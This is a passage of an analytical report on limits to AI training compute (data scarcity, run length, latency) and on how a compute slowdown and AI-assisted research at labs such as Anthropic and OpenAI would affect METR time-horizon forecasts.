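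Sparse models make the problem harder because they need more text and tolerate less repetition. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, small dense models could repeat their data eight times with little harm, but sparse ones began to perform worse at four repetitions. At 32, the sparse models did worse than the dense ones. The damage depended on a model's total parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token.

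Nesov's projections come close to that threshold. He assumes labs have up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. That would be enough for the leading models of 2026, but a 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much and a 2031 model 15 times. He splits the shortfall equally between extra passes over the data and extra parameters, so the 2031 model makes 3.9 passes and is about four times larger than it would be with unlimited data. A commenter on his post replied that labs may have much more data than he assumes, including code from their users.

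Better training methods can reduce the harm from repetition. Lovelace and colleagues cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent with strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the model's parameters toward zero. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained on copies of the text with random words hidden, and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, matched their baseline with 5.17 times less data by combining several methods, including averaging many models.

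Kim and colleagues predict that their gains will persist with larger datasets, but they measured the fivefold saving at 200 million tokens, a millionth of the data Nesov assumes labs have. Jha and colleagues found that no method they tried fully matched training on the same amount of fresh text.

### Images, synthetic text and tasks

Images and video could add about as much data as the web's text, or several times more. Epoch AI estimated that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second of video, that is roughly 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues put video alone at 1,350 trillion. The conversion rate is very uncertain, and one existing model uses 1,024 tokens per image. It's also unclear whether this data would improve a model's language and reasoning, since few researchers have studied how well learning carries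 over from pictures to text.

Labs can also have a model write new training text. The main danger is model collapse, in which models trained too heavily on other models' output stagnate or get worse. If each generation learns from the unchecked output of the last, errors can build up and rare material can disappear. Epoch AI considered the risk lowest where a program can check the output, for example by running code or verifying a calculation, because developers can then discard the failures. If the checks are unreliable, generating more text eventually stops improving its quality.

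Another approach is to rewrite human text and train on the new versions together with the originals. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that this yielded 3.4 to 3.7 times as many effective tokens as repetition for models with 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters. The 2-billion-parameter model beat one trained entirely on fresh text. Qin and colleagues found the opposite trend, with repetition overtaking paraphrasing as models grew. They calculated that paraphrasing would be ineffective for models with 7 billion or more parameters.

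The choice of rewriting model may explain some of this difference. Qin and colleagues used one with only 1.7 billion parameters. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that larger students, the models trained on the synthetic text, gained more from it, although the benefit of a stronger rewriting model eventually levelled off. The Llama model had learned from trillions of tokens, while its students had only 200 million tokens of real text, so it could pass on knowledge they lacked. When a frontier lab trains its best model, it has no rewriting model that has learned from more data. The megadocs paper argues that rewriting should still help with enough compute, even if the rewriting model learned from the same data as the student.

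Generating synthetic text also takes compute. Suppose a lab trains a model on text generated by an older model, using ten times the compute used to train the older one. Epoch AI estimated that generating a good enough dataset could then take as much compute as training the new model, though it called this estimate very speculative. If the estimate is right, a lab with a fixed compute budget could do a training run only half as large.

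Reinforcement learning needs much less new text because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. A single coding problem can provide many different training examples. The scarce input is then tasks that are hard enough to teach the model something and that a program can score reliably. Labs can make many such tasks for mathematics and software, but making them is much harder for work such as legal advice, where nobody can score an answer automatically.

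Moving compute into RL reduces the demand for text less than proportionally. If a lab puts half of a 10^28 FLOP run into RL, pretraining a dense model still needs about 129 trillion tokens, compared with 183 trillion if the whole run went to pretraining. RL also has diminishing returns, as described above.

A shortage of text looks unlikely to stop training runs from growing before 2030, since labs can use repeated, visual or synthetic data and RL tasks instead. It's more likely to reduce how much labs gain from each increase in compute. The size of that reduction is the main uncertainty, because the published experiments used models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than those the shortage will affect.

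### How long a run is worth continuing

Labs have also increased training compute by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates, from data on 38 leading language models, that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a lab that started later could use better chips and methods.

Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a certain date. If it has to choose its chips and methods when the run starts, the effective compute it gets by that date is proportional to:

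T × g^(−T)

A longer training run gives the chips more time to work, but it has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. The two effects balance when T = 1 / ln g, where T is the length of the run in years and g is the factor by which chips and methods together improve each year. Epoch AI estimates that each year chip price-performance improves 1.35-fold and better methods cut the compute needed threefold, so g is about 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months.

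This is a soft limit. By the same formula, a six-month run and a 12-month run both achieve about 94 percent of the maximum, so a lab can train for a year but gains nothing from the second six months. The best length also depends on how fast methods improve. It is about 12 months if they improve only twofold a year, and less than six months if they improve sixfold.

If Epoch AI's trend continues, leading training runs will reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with a 90 percent range of August 2025 to September 2029. Nesov assumes that labs pretrain their leading models for only three months. If so, run length could keep growing 1.4-fold a year until about 2030.

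When run length stops growing, compute loses one source of growth. Without a 1.4-fold annual increase in run length, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's older estimate of growth in run length since 2018, 1.53-fold a year, it would fall to about 3.3-fold. Over three years, compute would then grow 35- to 46-fold instead of 125-fold. Labs could make up the difference by adding chips faster. The number of chips in a run has grown 1.69-fold a year and would have to grow about 2.4-fold a year to replace the 1.4-fold increase in run length.

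### The latency limit

More chips can't shorten a training run indefinitely, because a model has to process its batches of data one after another. Each batch also has to go through the model layer by layer to produce predictions, and then back through the layers to calculate corrections.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the forward and backward passes take at least 110 microseconds per layer for each batch. They require eight matrix multiplications in sequence, each taking about 14 microseconds, and two-thirds of that time is communication between chips in the same server. If chips in different servers have to communicate at every step, the total can rise to about 400 microseconds. Larger models have more layers and train on more batches, so the minimum length of a training run increases with its compute.

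With 60 million tokens per batch, the largest run that could finish in nine months is about 6 × 10^31 FLOP at the faster speed and 7 × 10^30 FLOP at the slower one. By the same calculation, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take at least one to four weeks, so latency is very unlikely to limit pretraining this decade. If compute reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030 and kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach the low end of Epoch AI's range for the limit (3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP) in late 2032 and the high end in late 2034. Labs could raise the limit with larger batches, faster networks or models with fewer layers.

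RL could run into a time limit much sooner, because the model has to finish an attempt before a program can score it. At 80 tokens a second, Nesov's figure for serving large models, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 21 minutes. A thousand rounds in sequence would take about two weeks, or almost five months if each attempt were a million tokens long. Labs can overlap some rounds, but the model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself.

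### Signs that data or time has begun to bind

Leading labs publish little about their datasets, so developers of open models will probably provide the first direct evidence of a data shortage. If their datasets stop growing at around 40 trillion tokens while their training compute keeps rising, or if they start reporting five or more passes over most of their text, a lack of data has probably begun to limit training. If a lab published the compute and loss of several base models, a shortage would show up as loss falling by less than the scaling law predicts, with a wider gap for each larger model. OpenAI's published loss fell faster after February 2026, which is some evidence against a severe shortage so far, although OpenAI measured it only on code.

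The length of a training run is easier to check when a lab announces a start date. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next frontier Claude model in January 2027, so the release date will put an upper limit on the run's length. If several labs keep their runs at six to nine months even while they are short of chips, the time limit is probably starting to constrain them, because a lab that could still gain from a longer run would train longer to make up for the missing chips.

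## What a compute slowdown would do to AI capability

Shortages of money, chips, power or training time could slow the growth of a lab's compute from four- or fivefold a year to closer to twofold. How far planners should lower their expectations of AI models would depend on whether better methods can make up for the missing compute. The equation from Whitfill and colleagues, described earlier as the fifth assumption of a plan, implies that they can't, because labs find better methods through experiments that also need compute.

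### From compute to time horizon

The derivation starts from two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon at 50 percent reliability, and C is training compute. A is the factor by which better methods multiply training compute, so AC is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast methods improve (∝ means "is proportional to"). E is the compute a lab spends on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

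Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments outpace the growing difficulty of ideas, methods improve faster, which makes the next ideas harder and brings the rate back down. The rate therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

While compute grows as quickly as it does now, this takes only months. The first equation then gives the growth of the time horizon, where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent:

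growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

If the lab keeps dividing its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, C and E both grow as fast as the total, so:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

All these growth rates are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β, so the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold and doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR first reported. If compute only doubles each year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. The table applies the same rule to other rates from earlier sections.

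| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the time horizon | Increase in the time horizon over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 35× |
| 3× | 8.8 months | 17× |
| 2.6×, like the world's stock of chips | 10 months | 12× |
| 2× | 14 months | 6× |
| 1.4×, with flat spending | 29 months | 2.4× |

If compute stopped growing, the model implies that progress would fade to nothing, even though the lab kept running as many experiments as before.

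### The test and the forecast

The proportional result holds only if ε stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same methods but differ in training compute, so if ε is constant, log time horizon should rise linearly with log training compute, at the same slope in both families. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation among 30 data points.

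The line flattened among the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models grew. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under the 2022 scaling law, which raised R² to 0.949. A curve that bends downward fitted better, with an R² of 0.972. This is weak evidence that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller factor than the last.

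The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two model families, both from before labs trained models heavily with RL. The researchers also measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR normally does. Most importantly, the test checks only the first equation, not whether methods improve in proportion to experimental compute, which matters most in a slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend implies. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

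A compute slowdown delays more demanding milestones by longer, because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 percent time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours in early 2026. Reaching a month of work, or about 167 hours, would take 5.4 doublings. That is about three years if each doubling takes seven months, but more than six years if each takes 14.

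Some of the forecast's assumptions matter more than others. With the downward-bending curve, a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. A second variation adds human researchers as an input to better methods and assumes that their number keeps growing when compute slows. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, so the extra researchers make little difference.

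### The speed-up that compute does not explain

METR's later data do not fit the equation well. In its January 2026 revision, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If a doubling time of 196 days corresponds to fourfold annual growth in compute, 131 days would require eightfold growth and 89 days about 21-fold. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown much more slowly than that, about fivefold a year for the largest training runs and 17-fold over two years for all of OpenAI's computing power.

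Some of this speed-up was already visible when Whitfill and colleagues wrote their paper. On METR's older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Whitfill and colleagues assumed a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, so they averaged a slower period with a faster one.

One explanation is that labs found a new way to use compute. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay on the January revision, suggests that this was RL, which, as Ord also pointed out, labs could at first scale up without adding much to their total compute. It predicts that growth will return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years of 3.5-month doublings would have left time horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, without faster growth in spending. On this account, compute still drives progress, but labs occasionally find a better way to use it, and nobody can predict when they will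 find the next one.

The way METR measures horizons could also explain some of the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time a human needs doubles. He found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was 60 minutes.

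This can't account for all of the later growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, METR's estimate rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days, and both models were already past the easy stretch. The rate depends on how METR fits its curve. METR (2026) found in March that reasonable alternatives would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Lowering only the Opus 4.5 estimate by 35 percent would lengthen the doubling time to about 150 days, which is still shorter than under the old trend.

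Uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks affects the trend in time horizons less than it affects the horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed doubling times by less than 10 percent, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the trend.

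The newest models' time horizons are the hardest to measure. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. When METR revised the set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. A model that succeeds at nearly all the tasks in the set could have a horizon of 20 hours or 100. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's data therefore show a speed-up in 2024 and 2025 fairly clearly, but can't show whether it has lasted.

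### Better methods as a substitute for compute

If methods can improve without more compute, a slowdown would reduce AI progress less than the equation implies. Common estimates of how much these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result each year include about threefold, sixfold and anywhere from 16- to 60-fold. Whitfill and colleagues use time horizons to estimate a 3.5-fold yearly reduction, but their 95 percent range runs from about twofold to 37-fold, which includes most of the other estimates.

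These estimates disagree partly because researchers define "the same result" differently. Some measure how much less compute a new model needs to predict text as well as an old one, while others measure how much less it needs to match the old model's benchmark score. Benchmark comparisons also count improvements in RL and other later training, which comparisons of prediction error leave out. Estimates are higher still if they measure how little compute a small new model needs to match last year's best. Its developer may have trained it on answers from a larger model, which had to be trained first and took compute of its own.

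Whether methods keep improving when compute growth slows matters more to a planner than the size of the estimate. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year, and compute growth then falls to twofold a year.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Doubling time if methods keep their pace | Doubling time if methods slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9.7 months | 14 months |
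| 6× | 9.0 months | 14 months |
| 16× | 8.4 months | 14 months |
| 60× | 8.0 months | 14 months |

Whether methods depend on compute changes the doubling time by four to six months, while the twentyfold difference between the first and last rows changes it by less than two.

Algorithmic improvements could depend on compute because researchers need it to find and test new methods, and because some methods bring large gains only in large models. Epoch AI tested several known improvements by measuring how much extra compute a model without them needed to reach the same prediction error. Three that did not depend on scale (two changes to the model's design and a faster way of running one of its main steps) together cut the compute needed about 3.5-fold, even in a small model. This is a one-time gain from methods published over several years, so it can't be compared with a yearly rate. But it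 shows that a lab short of compute could still find and use some valuable improvements.

Gains that appear only at scale are a bigger problem for such a lab. If most future improvements work only at scale, slower growth in training runs would also delay the benefit from new methods, and progress would be close to what Whitfill and colleagues predict. Amodei has said that leading labs regularly find small improvements equivalent to about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes medium ones equivalent to about twice as much, and occasionally one equivalent to ten times as much. He did not say how many of these improvements work only in large models.

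### AI systems that do AI research

The second equation has experiments as its only input. Suppose instead that research labor is the only input and that AI systems supply it. Better methods would let the same chips do more research, so labor would grow in proportion to A. Replacing E with A in the second equation gives:

growth of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even with no new chips, and if it is below 1, progress slows. In its study of such an acceleration, Forethought estimates a similar measure of returns at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It gives about a 60 percent chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least for a time, after AI had fully automated AI research.

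Progress is harder to accelerate when research also depends on compute for experiments. In the variation with human researchers, labor has a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute a weight of 0.33. With compute fixed, progress accelerates only if 0.67 × λ/β is above 1. The estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is 0.95, which gives a product of 0.64, so automated research would keep improving methods, but at a slowing rate. An AI system that gets better at choosing experiments might add more to research than this formula predicts, because the only measure of labor in it is quantity.

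The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from Anthropic, although the company's compute was also growing at the time. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal test scores and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

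METR also considered whether a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could explain the speed-up. It concluded that these might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems). People still led the research, and AI mainly assisted them.

The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its range suggests. Lorica notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi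 concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he agreed AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to know by exactly how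 much.

By contrast, Naam reports that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, though they leave open how much came from AI. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute. Anthropic's other research compute also grew. Judging by its compute bills and the minimum shares for training, research and internal use, its spending on research compute grew about 4.9-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

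Under the Whitfill equation, the growth in this spending isn't enough to explain the speed-up. If spending had previously grown fourfold a year, and chips became cheaper at a steady 1.4-fold a year, the time horizon should have grown only about 11 percent faster. If spending had previously grown threefold a year, it should have grown 34 percent faster. Either AI assistance and better methods account for most of the rest, or the index exaggerates the speed-up.

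OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents on its researchers' own work instead of benchmarks. It estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 percent at launching them.

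Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50 percent time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 130 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two data points for each month are too few for a precise estimate, especially of a horizon so far below the shortest task in the data. But Naam, who uses fuller data and adjusts for ambiguous tasks, also puts OpenAI's 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes, and Google's at nine. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as high as these figures, and argues that the gap is growing.

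A research agent that succeeds half the time can still save a lot of labor if someone checks its output, but one that runs unattended for days has to be far more reliable. The OpenAI data are therefore more consistent with what METR found at Anthropic, where AI was a useful assistant under human direction, than with the idea that AI will soon take over the research.

### Experiments still need compute

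Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the Anthropic findings already refute the strongest version of the claim that compute limits research. Under that version of the claim, extra labor should have made little difference because growth in compute had not sped up, yet progress roughly doubled. He thinks compute could still become the bottleneck later, and points out that labs might improve their methods much more slowly if they couldn't try them in ever larger training runs.

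His argument shows that labor can speed up research while compute grows quickly, but not what labor can do when compute stays flat, because Anthropic's compute was multiplying the whole time.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, includes both effects. Automated coding lets a lab run experiments faster, but further gains in coding help less as the lab runs short of compute for those experiments. Better research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, still helps at that point. Depending on the settings, the model's results range from superintelligence within months of full automation to an acceleration that fades until the lab gets more compute.

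Compute therefore matters a lot in the model even with heavy automation. In one run with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, stopping all growth in training and experimental compute at the start of 2027 delays the full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Progress is about four times slower, a much larger slowdown than most of the doubling times in the table above would suggest. It still continues, whereas in the Whitfill model it would eventually stop.

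A sudden loss of compute is a different case, which the Whitfill equation can't describe because it relates only growth rates. A modified version of the AI Futures model compares a lab whose research compute is frozen with one that loses nine-tenths of it and is then frozen. Each improvement in methods benefits only the training done after its discovery, so the lab keeps its existing models but improves them more slowly. After an adjustment period, progress is slower by this factor:

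N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here k is the factor by which the cut slows research directly, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The lab with less compute needs better methods to reach the same capability, and better methods are harder to discover. If k is 4 and β is 1, for instance, progress is 6.3 times slower.

Simulations across many settings give a median slowdown of about six times, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. So even with extensive automation, the lab recovers only part of what it lost. These figures rely heavily on AI researchers' guesses about how much experimental compute matters, because nobody has tested this directly. The simulations also apply the cut equally to training, experiments and automated researchers, whereas a real lab would protect whichever was most valuable.

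### What would settle the question

The clearest test would be a slowdown at a lab that kept publishing its results. If the lab's compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, Whitfill and colleagues would expect the time horizon to double about every 14 months. If methods kept improving at the same pace despite the slowdown, it would double every eight to ten months. After one year, the horizon would have grown about 1.8-fold in the first case and 2.3- to 2.8-fold in the second. METR's estimates for a single model are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so the difference might not be clear until the third year, when total growth would be about sixfold in the first case and 13- to 23-fold in the second.

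A lab could find out much sooner how much compute AI agents can replace by giving similar research teams the same agents but different compute budgets for experiments. If a team with a quarter of the compute found improvements nearly as valuable, agents could replace a good deal of compute. The lab would then have to test whether those improvements kept their value in a large model. So far, OpenAI has only asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent, which shows how much they value the agents but not how much compute the agents could replace.

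Anthropic promised in November to publish an analysis of how fast its models are improving. The most useful addition would be yearly figures for its experimental compute alongside its capability index. Readers could then tell whether progress per unit of research compute has risen or the company has just been running many more experiments.
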